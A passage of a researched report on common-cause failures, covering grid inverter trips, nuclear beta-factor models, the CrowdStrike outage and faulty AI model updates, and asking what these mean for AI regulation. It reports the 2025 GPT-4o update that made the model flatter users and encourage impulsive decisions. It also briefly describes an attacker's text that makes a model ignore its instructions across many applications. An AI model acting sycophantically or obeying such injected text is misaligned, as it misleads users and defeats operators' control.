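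Companies do have response duties, since their plans must include a response, but that doesn't answer Haddad's point about joint defence. Each company will watch its own sites and may pay little attention to one odd login at a small substation. Someone who could see the same login at thirty companies would take it more seriously. The existing plans must cover reporting, which helps if companies recognise what they have seen and report it quickly.

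### The Blue Cut fire

Four years before SolarWinds, many small parts of the grid failed together without an attacker. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire reached major power lines in southern California and caused fifteen short circuits. One of these, at 11:45 a.m., lasted about 42 milliseconds before protective equipment cleared it normally. Solar plants across a wide area cut their output by a total of 1,178 MW.

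Those plants stopped because of how their inverters responded to the short circuit, according to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017). The short circuit itself had not disconnected any of them. An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. NERC attributed the loss to three kinds of response, and its rounded figures for them add up to slightly more than the total.

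| Output lost | What the inverters did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| About 700 MW | Misread the grid's frequency as below 57 hertz and shut down for about five minutes | Wait five seconds before shutting down for low frequency |
| About 450 MW | Paused when the voltage fell below 90% of normal, then took about two minutes to recover | Return to full output within five seconds |
| About 100 MW | Shut down because of excess direct current after they had paused | None yet, as the manufacturers were still looking for the cause |

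The grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz, never fell below 59.867. The short circuit had briefly distorted the voltage wave, so the inverters calculated a false frequency. They were set to shut down within 10 milliseconds, which left no time for the distortion to pass. When manufacturers replayed recordings of the event through their inverters, one model produced almost exactly this error.

The setting came from a misreading of a NERC standard, which had a table listing "instantaneous trip" beside 57 hertz. NERC meant that an inverter was allowed to shut down at that frequency if it needed to protect itself, but many manufacturers believed that it had to. The pauses at low voltage were even more widespread, because most inverters then in service were set to do this. Buying from several manufacturers would have given little protection, because they had all built in the same response.

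This was a common-mode failure and not a cascade, because the plants all reacted in the same way to the same disturbance.

The grid coped with the loss. About two-thirds of the lost output returned within five minutes, and the frequency recovered in about seven. Once engineers knew what to look for, they found ten similar events by May 2017, three of them on the day of the fire. Simulations suggested that a single short circuit could cause up to 7,200 MW of solar generation to pause, nearly five times the reserve figure behind the CIP-002 threshold. If all of it had shut down completely, the grid would have automatically cut off some customers. NERC described that as an absolute worst case that it did not expect, and it chose the five-second limit on recovery to leave a safe margin.

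NERC also decided to alert the industry and review the wording of its standard. The remedies dealt with particular settings, and some were hard to apply to old equipment. At least one manufacturer said 40% of its installed inverters would need major changes or replacement to keep running at low voltage.

The wider problem has continued. In April 2023, an ordinary fault caused a widespread loss of solar output in Utah, and NERC's *2023 Southwest UT Disturbance Report* again described such losses as a significant risk. In March 2024, a fault in the western grid led to the loss of 1,046 MW from 28 solar and wind units. Two faults in May led to losses of 532 MW and 698 MW, according to *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* by WECC, the reliability body for that grid. The later events may have had different technical causes, but in each, many generators reacted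 badly to a fault that the grid had handled correctly.

### From grid computers to AI

NERC could examine the joint risk by ordering companies to hand over data and comparing sites across hundreds of owners. An AI regulator would need a similar power to learn which applications run on which model.

The three new controls are less useful as a guide because they are meant to keep intruders out. Suppose forty small utilities use the same AI model to forecast demand, and the vendor sends them a faulty update. The vendor's engineer logs in with a genuine account and a protected password, and the update contains no malicious code. All three controls would work as intended without preventing errors in the forty forecasts. Checks at the time of purchase, which NERC left to a voluntary guideline, would be more likely to reveal the weakness, although each utility would still assess the vendor separately.

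The remedies for the Blue Cut failure fit this case better. They made each inverter tolerate a brief disturbance and recover quickly, whatever the cause. A utility could similarly keep using its last reasonable forecast for a while when a new one looks wildly different. But a regulator that wrote this into a standard would have to specify the details carefully, because forty utilities following the same fallback rule could all make the same mistake at once, as the inverters did.

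Attacks and defects also differ in their reach. An attacker can combine targets that run unrelated software and wait for a day when reserves are low. A defect directly affects only the systems that contain it, and nobody chooses when it causes a failure, though a heatwave or some other shared trigger may expose it everywhere at once. The number of applications that depend on a model therefore limits how many a defect in it can directly affect, but is a much weaker guide to how much an attacker could reach. Attackers can also exploit shared software. In the SolarWinds attack, they used a shared product to reach many organisations and could choose when to act. An attacker who found a flaw in a widely used AI model could do the same.

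Another difference is that grid engineers can add up potential losses in megawatts, and the reserve gives them a natural limit for the total. There is no such unit for the combined failure of a bank's loan-scoring tool and a phone company's chatbot. A regulator could set a threshold in megawatts for AI tools that control power plants, but would need another measure for a model that serves many industries.

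Past records are a better guide to the frequency of accidental failures than of attacks, because defects tend to recur until somebody fixes them, while attackers change their methods. The Californian engineers found eleven events in nine months by checking their records for the same pattern. Regulators could do this for shared AI models if operators recorded which model and version each failure involved.

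## How nuclear safety analysis counts common-cause failures

Nuclear engineers calculate how often safety equipment will fail, and for about fifty years they have tried to include failures that share a cause. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* traces the first guidance on doing this to a 1975 US reactor safety study. Engineers now have standard formulas and decades of plant records from which to estimate the parameters.

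### Why two breakers were not enough

A reactor must be able to cool itself and shut down even when equipment breaks, so designers install duplicate pumps, generators and circuit breakers. If each of two pumps fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, and the failures are independent, both fail once in a million attempts. With a third pump, all three fail once in a billion. Early calculations often multiplied probabilities this way. But duplicate pumps usually come from the same manufacturer, stand in the same building and depend on the same maintenance crew, so whatever stops one may well stop the others.

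On 25 February 1983, Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey was starting up when the water level in a steam generator fell too low. The protection system signalled the reactor to shut down. Either of two identical circuit breakers could have shut it down by cutting power to the control rods, but neither opened, according to *Bulletin 83-01* (1983) from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Operators shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later.

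According to an NRC letter, the plant's owner blamed poor maintenance of the breakers. The industry had sent the NRC various estimates of how likely a reactor was to fail to respond to a shutdown signal, and NRC staff already considered them very uncertain.

### The beta-factor model

The engineer Karl Fleming proposed a simple correction in the 1970s. Let p be the probability that one unit fails when needed, and let β, the beta factor, be the fraction of those failures that strike all similar units at once. Each unit then fails from a shared cause with probability βp and for its own reasons with probability (1−β)p. For two units:

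P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1−β)p)²

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the shared part is 0.0001 and the separate part is 0.00000081. The two units therefore fail together about once in 10,000 attempts, about a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

| Units installed | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
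| Two | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Three | 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 10,000 |

The third unit adds almost no protection, because it does not affect failures with a shared cause. Halving β, the fraction of failures with a shared cause, would nearly halve the risk. Even if only one failure in 1,000 had a shared cause, the chance of losing both units in a two-unit system would be double what it would be if they failed independently.

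The same formula applies to backups for AI, which the European Commission's draft guidelines let providers take into account. Suppose a tool fails once in 1,000 uses and its backup runs on the same model, with β = 0.5 as in the earlier example of 100 operators. The backup then prevents only half of the failures, compared with 99.9% if the two failed independently.

### Failures that hit part of a group

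The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every unit in the group. In practice, a bad batch of lubricant might stop two pumps out of four. The alpha-factor model, which US reactor studies commonly use, allows for this. For a group of m units, engineers count the failure events in which exactly k units failed, n_k, and divide by the total number of events:

α_k = n_k / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_m)

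Suppose a group of four pumps has had 100 failure events, of which 95 stopped one pump, three stopped two pumps, and two stopped all four. Then α₁ is 0.95, α₂ is 0.03, α₃ is 0 and α₄ is 0.02.

*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when motor-driven pumps installed in pairs fail to start, about 11 failure events in 1,000 disable both pumps. Each of these events counts as two pump failures, so β is about 2%. The share of events that disable both pumps varies by cause. It is about 35 in 1,000 for environmental causes such as heat or debris, about 19 for human error and about 15 for design faults.

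An AI regulator would need something like alpha factors, because a faulty model update might affect only the operators that had installed the newest version. However, a group of 100 applications has 100 alpha factors, and nobody has yet seen the events needed to estimate most of them.

### Where the numbers come from

The NRC's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (NUREG/CR-4780, 1988) set out a standard method. A second guide, NUREG/CR-5485, followed in 1998. Analysts first group components that could plausibly fail together, usually because they have the same purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or surroundings. They then search plant records for failures that shared a cause.

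Idaho National Laboratory keeps a database of common-cause failures for the NRC and updates its estimates every five years from the latest 15 years of records. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives the estimates based on records through 2020. Ma and colleagues count 164 events from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020, two of which disabled a whole group. The decline is good for safety, but they warn that having fewer events will make future estimates harder.

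The database also has a gap similar to the one in per-application tiering. Idaho collects events one reactor at a time, although many sites have several reactors. Ma and colleagues report a concern that using these figures across reactors would exaggerate the risk, because equipment in separate units probably has less in common. The NRC has also warned that analysts can overestimate common-cause failures. That may be true for worn bearings, but a flood can disable equipment at several reactors at once, as the tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi did to backup generators in March 2011. Idaho now plans a limited study of failures across reactors on the same site.

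Where records are scarce, engineers can estimate β from a checklist. Part 6 of IEC 61508, a widely used International Electrotechnical Commission standard for electronic safety systems, contains one. A draft of that part (IEC, 1997) gives points for precautions against shared failures: 5 for training designers to understand common causes, 3 for running all signal and power cables separately, and 20 for testing against heat, vibration and other stresses. A higher total gives a lower β.

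The draft compares four electronic systems that differ only in their diversity and self-tests. The percentages are for failures that the self-tests can detect.

| | Good self-tests | Poor self-tests |
|---|---|---|
| Different designs | 0.5% | 2% |
| Identical designs | 1% | 5% |

Better tests lower the figure more than different designs do. Shared causes often disable units minutes or days apart, so a system that detects the first failure may have time to shut down safely. The lower values apply only if the system does shut down safely.

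Such scores depend heavily on judgement, and field data can contradict them. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It proposed β values of 11% to 20% for valves, detectors and other safety equipment, compared with the 5% to 7% assumed in an industry handbook. Earlier predictions may therefore have been too optimistic by a factor of two or more. Results also differed widely between installations, and some had no common-cause failures in certain kinds of equipment.

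| Equipment | Typical β |
|---|---|
| Control electronics (IEC draft) | 0.5–5% |
| Sensors and actuators (IEC draft) | 1–10% |
| Pairs of motor-driven pumps in US reactors (from Ma and colleagues) | About 2% |
| Oil and gas safety equipment (Hauge and colleagues) | 11–20% |

*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives a similar range of about 1% to 10% for well-designed equipment, with higher values where units share their design, surroundings or maintenance.

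### Software and the case for diversity

None of these values is for software, and IEC limits its checklist to hardware-related failures. Two copies of a program contain the same bugs and will usually make the same mistake given the same input, whereas two pumps of the same type wear at different rates. Most duplicate digital systems in reactors use similar platforms or software, according to *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (2021), so a single design flaw could disable all of them.

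*Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for finding software failures with a shared cause, estimating their probability and working out their effects on the plant. But predicting how software will fail is still the hardest part of analysing digital controls, according to *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation* (2020).

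The NRC therefore relies on two design principles. Defence in depth means several layers of protection, so that an accident has to get past all of them. Diversity means doing the same job with different equipment or methods. Under a 1993 policy, designers assume that a shared fault disables the digital protection system during an accident, and check whether the plant can cope. If it can't, they must add another means of protection that the same fault is unlikely to affect. A 2023 revision allows measures other than diversity where a risk assessment supports them. The basic check needs no estimate of β, because designers assume the shared failure happens.

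Diversity only helps if the two systems do not share the cause of failure. After Salem, an NRC task force attributed the event to poor maintenance and management, yet its main remedy for reactors of that make was a second shutdown system of a different design. NRC meeting notes record that W. Kerr asked how this remedy matched the problem. His question was a good one because a crew that neglects two breakers may also neglect a third device. Similarly, two grid operators with different AI models would still fail together if both models used the same faulty weather data.

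Ma and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of dependence that people often confuse. In the first, duplicate copies of a system fail for the same reason, and a beta or alpha factor can describe how often this happens. In the second, one digital system controls several pieces of equipment, which all stop when it fails. They argue that engineers should enter the second kind directly into their model of the plant instead of estimating it with a factor.

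### How far β carries over to AI

Several researchers have already applied β to AI. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three language models read the official hazard statements for nine chemicals and take a majority vote. They had no measured value for the shared fraction, so they tried values from 0 to 1, and their upper estimate of the system's failure rate rose only from 6.2% to 7.2%. This small rise is less reassuring than it looks because they defined the fraction relative to the best model, which hardly ever failed, so even a value of 1 added few shared failures.

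Their data were also too sparse to measure the fraction. If the two weaker models had failed independently, both should have failed in about three test runs, but they never failed together. However, the failures came from only four chemicals, and Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that chance alone would produce no overlap 57% of the time. They had tested each chemical ten times per model, so their many answers came from few separate cases.

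For regulators too, the most obvious obstacle is a lack of suitable records. Public databases of AI incidents rely largely on news reports, which cover large shared failures but miss most small separate ones. Estimating β requires data on both, and omitting the small failures would make the estimate too high. AI models also change every few months. If a vendor released a new version every four months, a 15-year window like Idaho's would cover 45 versions, and regulators could learn little about the current model from the oldest records.

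Another difficulty is that β depends on the inputs. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the beta-factor model to AI systems that check other AI systems, and points out that two reviewers with no shared components can still miss the same hard cases. Suppose two unrelated models each fail on 1% of routine inputs and 50% of unusual ones, and 2% of inputs are unusual. When one model fails, the other will then also fail about 26% of the time. If a heatwave raises the share of unusual inputs to 20%, that figure rises to 46%, although neither model has changed.

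An attacker can raise β towards 1. Someone who finds a text that makes a model ignore its instructions can send it to every application that uses the model. Some applications may have filters that block it, but an estimate of β based on accidental failures would not show how many would fail together.

### What regulators could still estimate

β is often unnecessary for a model that a vendor hosts for many customers. The customers all depend on one service, so its outage record shows how often they all lose the model together. If the service is unavailable 0.1% of the time, every application that relies on it loses the model for the same period of about nine hours a year. A regulator would need the vendor's outage record and a list of customers that have no fallback.

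A model's wrong answers are easier to study than pump failures, because researchers can give thousands of test questions to several models in an afternoon. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) found that two instances of one model both failed on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. Even a low β would be measurable. If one application failed on 300 separate test questions and a second got all of them right, an analyst could be 95% confident that the two share fewer than 1% of such failures. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest estimating the shared fraction from such tests and repeating the assessment whenever a model, its instructions or its mix of uses changes. The estimate would hold only for questions like those in the test.

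For faulty updates and attacks, the NRC's approach to software is more useful than guessing β. A regulator could ask each operator to assume that its model fails at the same time as everyone else's, and to show how it would respond. This would also expose fallback plans that work for one company but fail when a hundred use them at once, such as sending all customers to the same emergency call centre.

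A checklist modeled on IEC 61508 could cover the remaining cases. It might give points for a fallback that uses no AI, for delaying updates until other customers have tried them, and for tests that detect bad output before anyone acts on it. Regulators could use the scores to rank applications immediately. Converting the scores into percentages would require failure records, and the oil and gas data give reason not to trust such percentages until someone has checked them.

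## Faulty updates that reached every customer at once

A software company can send a faulty update to all its customers within an hour. The security company CrowdStrike did this on 19 July 2024 and crashed millions of Windows computers. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released faulty changes to widely used AI products, which kept running but gave worse answers, in some cases for weeks.

### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

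CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, watches for signs of attack through a program called a sensor, which runs on each customer's computers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of sensor update. New versions went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, CrowdStrike sent out small files of detection rules to respond quickly to new methods of attack. It did not release these files in stages, and customers had no similar way to delay them.

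The fault dated from February 2024, when version 7.11 of the sensor added a template for rules about how Windows programs exchange data. The template's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm as long as every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field, because a wildcard matches anything and the sensor never had to look up the missing value.

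CrowdStrike had several chances to find the mismatch. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why it missed them all:

- The 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard in the 21st field.
- A stress test in March used a rule that matched any value.
- The four rules that CrowdStrike released in March and April also had the wildcard, and they worked.
- The program that checked new rules before release assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values.

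The template's four successful releases were weak evidence that it was safe, because each had repeated the same easy test. The checks themselves were prone to common-cause failure, since one untested assumption caused all of them to fail.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. Sensors that received this rule tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, read an invalid part of memory instead and crashed. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so Windows crashed too. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later.

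This protected computers that had not yet received the file but did not repair the ones that had crashed. Some recovered after several restarts, but many needed a technician to work on them directly. By 29 July, about 99% of sensors were back online.

### Why under 1% of computers did so much damage

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Microsoft attributed the broad effects to CrowdStrike's use by companies that run many critical services. *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update* (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, 2024) cites CrowdStrike's own figure that 298 of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, used its software. A regulator measuring concentration would therefore have found less than 1% by counting affected Windows devices, but about 60% by counting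 large US companies that used the software.

| Sector | What failed | What kept working |
|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Five US airlines grounded flights and cancelled thousands | Most had recovered after the weekend |
| Banks | Some customers could not reach their accounts, and some staff could not log in | Problems differed from bank to bank |
| Emergency services | Dispatch computers in Phoenix and Portland; 911 calls in Alaska and in Middletown, Ohio | Phoenix and Portland handled calls manually; Alaska and Middletown gave out other phone numbers |
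| Phone companies | Office computers and customer service at some companies | Landline and mobile networks |

The Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024) notes that people in some areas could still ring 911 centres whose computers had stopped. If the same update had also stopped the phone networks, staff could not have fallen back on writing down callers' details by hand.

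The best measurements come from hospitals. Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning hospital networks over the internet to detect ransomware attacks when the outage began. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), they report disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 directly concerned patients, including fetal monitoring and access to medical images. Most services whose recovery they could time came back within six hours, but 43 were down for more than two days.

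Tully and colleagues observed the networks from outside, so they could not tell whether doctors at a given hospital had found another way to reach patient records. Because they inferred the cause from the timing, some failures could have been coincidental. However, their scans of one type of connection to patient records found 128 failures on 19 July, compared with an average of six a day over the previous two weeks, so coincidence could plausibly explain only a few of the 128.

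The computers that escaped did so largely by luck. Mac and Linux machines did not crash, and neither did Windows machines with a sensor older than version 7.11. Customers that stayed one or two versions behind as a precaution were safe only if their version was more than four months old. Computers that were offline during the 78 minutes also escaped. It was just after midnight in New York, so this spared office laptops switched off for the night but not dispatch centres and hospitals working through it.

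The same fault also did much more damage at some airlines than at others. Delta cancelled more than 5,500 flights and accounted for about two-thirds of all cancellations worldwide on the following Monday, when most of its competitors had recovered. The shared update explains why the airlines failed together, but not why Delta took so much longer to recover. That part of the harm depended on the operator, and duties placed on individual operators could reduce it.

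### Which tier Falcon would get

As the law firm Cuatrecasas notes, the EU's draft guidelines leave systems intended exclusively for cybersecurity out of the infrastructure category. Falcon's use of AI would not have brought the faulty file under review either. The sensor contains machine-learning models, but CrowdStrike describes the detection rules as separate from them, so an assessor who examined only Falcon's AI might have found nothing wrong.

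Falcon's sensor ran in the kernel, so its failure stopped the computer it was protecting. If a regulator had asked each customer to grade Falcon, a customer who considered only the few hours without protection might have given it a moderate grade. To avoid that mistake, customers would have to consider what a product can damage as well as what it is for. The mistake has nothing to do with correlation, and a single hospital could have corrected it on its own.

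Putting Falcon in the highest tier would have only partly helped a dispatch centre. The centre might have had to test each update before installing it, but it could not do that with updates to the detection rules. It could have practised taking calls by hand, which would have shortened the disruption. Only CrowdStrike could have prevented the crash, and the tier a customer assigns to Falcon imposes no duties on CrowdStrike.

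The Congressional Research Service describes a similar gap in US phone regulation. The Federal Communications Commission requires phone companies to report outages that may affect 911 calls, but has limited authority over the IT suppliers that connect to emergency systems. CrowdStrike advertised on its website how many large companies used its software, so a regulator with power over such suppliers could have identified it as a shared component before July 2024.

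### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and made the sensor check the length of the input list before reading from it. It began testing every field with non-wildcard values. It also began releasing detection rules in stages, pausing after each stage to look for crashes, and gave customers more control over when they receive the rules.

If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the same computers and waited for crash reports, the update would probably have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. But staged releases also delay protection against the new attacks that the rules in these files are meant to catch, and customers in the last stage wait longest.

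Microsoft, whose system had crashed, also made changes. It required the security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the effects (Microsoft, 2025). It also planned to let some of them test products that run outside the kernel, where a similar bug would be less likely to crash the whole computer. Another feature, Quick Machine Recovery, repairs computers remotely when they cannot start. If it works as intended, technicians will have to visit far fewer machines after the next bad update.

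### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and it completed the release the next day. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, which AI researchers call sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a tentative explanation. In one stage of training, several sources score a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI believes that this score and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main score that had kept sycophancy in check.

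The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was a kind of staged release, and it failed because OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped to cause the problem. A model that had learned to please its users would naturally get good ratings from them. Trying an update on a few people first protects everyone else only if those people, or the company watching them, can recognise the fault.

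By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had fully withdrawn the update about five days after first releasing it.

OpenAI did not publish the share of conversations that the fault affected. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, which is an upper limit on how many people could have encountered the fault. The company describes the update as a change to ChatGPT, so the episode is weaker evidence about applications that other businesses had built on the same model.

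OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before releases and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block one, even when user ratings are good.

### Three overlapping bugs in Claude

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain about the quality of the answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run the models, rather than to any change in the models themselves.

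| Fault | Cause | Known reach | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour | 5 August to 4 September; the fix reached all platforms by 18 September |
| Corrupted text | A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips sometimes produced, for example, Thai characters in English answers | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4; no share published | 25 August to 2 September |
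| Missing words | A compiler bug sometimes removed the likeliest next word from the choices | Haiku 3.5, and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3; no share published | 25 August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

The misrouting affected few requests at first. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine, unrelated change to how it spread work among its servers, which sent many more requests to the wrong ones. The routing was also "sticky", so if someone's first message went to the wrong server, later ones probably would too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one misrouted message.

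The compiler bug had been present for months. Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, then picking from the likelier ones. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find these candidates, and under certain conditions it missed the most likely one. A workaround that Anthropic added in December 2024 for a related problem happened to hide the error. Engineers removed the workaround in late August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

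Anthropic needed about four weeks to find the misrouting. Its evaluations were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. It also did not run them continuously on the live service, where the router was making the errors. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody at first connected them with that day's adjustment. Anthropic first described the bugs publicly on 9 September in a status page post, *Model output quality* (2025), and credited detailed user reports with helping to find them.

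How much the bugs affected customers depended heavily on where they bought Claude. At its peak, the misrouting affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service, but 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and less than 0.0004% on Google's. The other two bugs did not reach either cloud company's customers. Two hospitals using the same Claude model could therefore have had quite different experiences that August. A register that recorded only each operator's model would have shown them as equally exposed, so it would also need to record who ran the model for each operator.

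Running a service on different systems can limit how far a fault spreads, but it can also make the fault harder to find. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and each bug caused different symptoms on different systems, which made the complaints look random. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, who wondered whether the flexibility justified the harm to development speed and users.

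### The same problem in 2026

After those bugs, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and more testing on its live systems. Some of its products got worse again the following spring, and its tests again failed to catch the causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes:

- On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code so that users would not have to wait so long. It reversed this on 7 April after users objected.
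- On 26 March, it tried to save costs by clearing Claude's old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the model to keep its messages short, which made its programming worse. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

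Anthropic deliberately changed the default and had explained the choice to users, so only the other two are silent faults like the 2025 bugs. None of the three reached businesses that connected their own software directly to Claude. Anthropic did not publish the share of users affected.

The memory bug passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated test. It appeared only in sessions that someone had left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When it later had two of its models review the faulty code, with the surrounding code for context, Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not. The instruction to write less had passed weeks of testing, but one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop.

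InfoQ (2026) adds that many Anthropic staff were using different versions of Claude Code from the public. It also describes an audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 files of recorded Claude Code sessions and found that Claude had begun editing code sooner, after less research. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything she reported, but the symptoms match closely. Encouragingly, her audit shows that a customer with good records can detect a change in a supplier's model without access to the supplier's systems.

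Anthropic has now promised gradual releases, with time to observe the effects, for any change that might make Claude less capable.

### Loud and silent faults

None of these AI faults is known to have caused an infrastructure failure. Most of the documented harm was bad advice, poor code and wasted time. But a power company or hospital that relied on a shared model could receive a similar fault in the same way.

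| Event | Time until the company recognised the fault | Time until it withdrew or fixed the change |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's detection rules, 2024 | At most 78 minutes | 78 minutes, then days of repairs to computers |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | About 3 days | About 5 days |
| Misrouted Claude requests, 2025 | About 4 weeks | 30 days, or longer on some platforms |
| Claude Code memory bug, 2026 | More than a week | 15 days |

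CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed computers, so anyone looking at one knew at once that it had stopped. The AI faults were harder to notice because the service stayed up and most answers looked normal. Obvious faults do their harm quickly, but they also prompt people to use their backups. Dispatchers in Phoenix started writing by hand because their screens had gone dark. If the screens had shown slightly wrong addresses instead, the dispatchers would have had no reason to switch to handwriting, even though it would have worked just as well.

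OpenAI and Anthropic could repair their faulty updates by restoring an earlier version on their own servers, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had to recover their machines. But restoring a model does not correct what people have already done with its answers. A grid operator that learned in September that its maintenance model had been unreliable since early August would have to recheck a month of decisions.

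The silent faults also differed in how strongly they made users fail together. When Anthropic misrouted 0.8% of requests, the fault reached many customers but spoiled only a small share of each one's answers, and seldom for many customers at the same moment. The effect was closer to a small rise in everyone's error rate than to a hundred tools failing on the same day. The GPT-4o update pushed answers in the same direction for everyone who used it. A shared bias like that would be more dangerous in infrastructure because, as with a shared demand forecast, the errors would not cancel out.

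A weak silent fault is hard for one operator to detect, even with perfect records. Suppose 100 operators each send a shared model 1,000 requests a day and each normally get about 100 bad answers, with a daily standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5. If a fault adds eight bad answers a day for each operator, the increase is well within the usual variation. One operator would need about two weeks of records for the total excess to reach three standard deviations, a common threshold for taking a signal seriously. If the 100 operators combined their records, they would see 800 extra bad answers on the first day against a standard deviation of about 95, an excess of more than eight standard deviations.

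The calculation assumes that somebody checks every answer and that the normal error rate is steady, and neither is likely. It still explains why complaints from many users helped Anthropic find bugs that its own tests had missed. Each operator could also test the live model every day with a fixed set of questions that have known answers, which would cost little and would not require anyone to share private conversations. The test would need to resemble the operator's real work, because one that never leaves a session idle for an hour would not have caught the memory bug.

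## Experiments on whether different AI models make the same errors

An operator that depends on one AI model can buy a second one from another vendor. The second model keeps working if the first vendor's servers go down or that vendor releases a faulty update, but it protects against wrong answers only where the two models make different mistakes. In most experiments, models from different vendors share many more mistakes than they would if their mistakes were independent, although mixing vendors still helps.

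### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Software engineers faced this question long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification, and the system runs them all and takes the majority answer. If each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, the majority is wrong on about three inputs in a million.

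In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked without contact with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

Their statistical test starts from p_i, the share of inputs on which program i fails. If failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given input is P₀, the product of all the (1 − p_i). The chance P₁ that exactly one fails follows in the same way. Two or more therefore fail together with probability P = 1 − P₀ − P₁, and over T inputs this should happen about TP times. If it happens K times, then

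z = (K − TP) / √(TP(1 − P))

measures how far the result lies from independence. Chance alone puts z beyond 2.576 in either direction only 1% of the time. The students' programs failed together far more often than that allows, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence. A few geometric calculations caused many of the shared failures.

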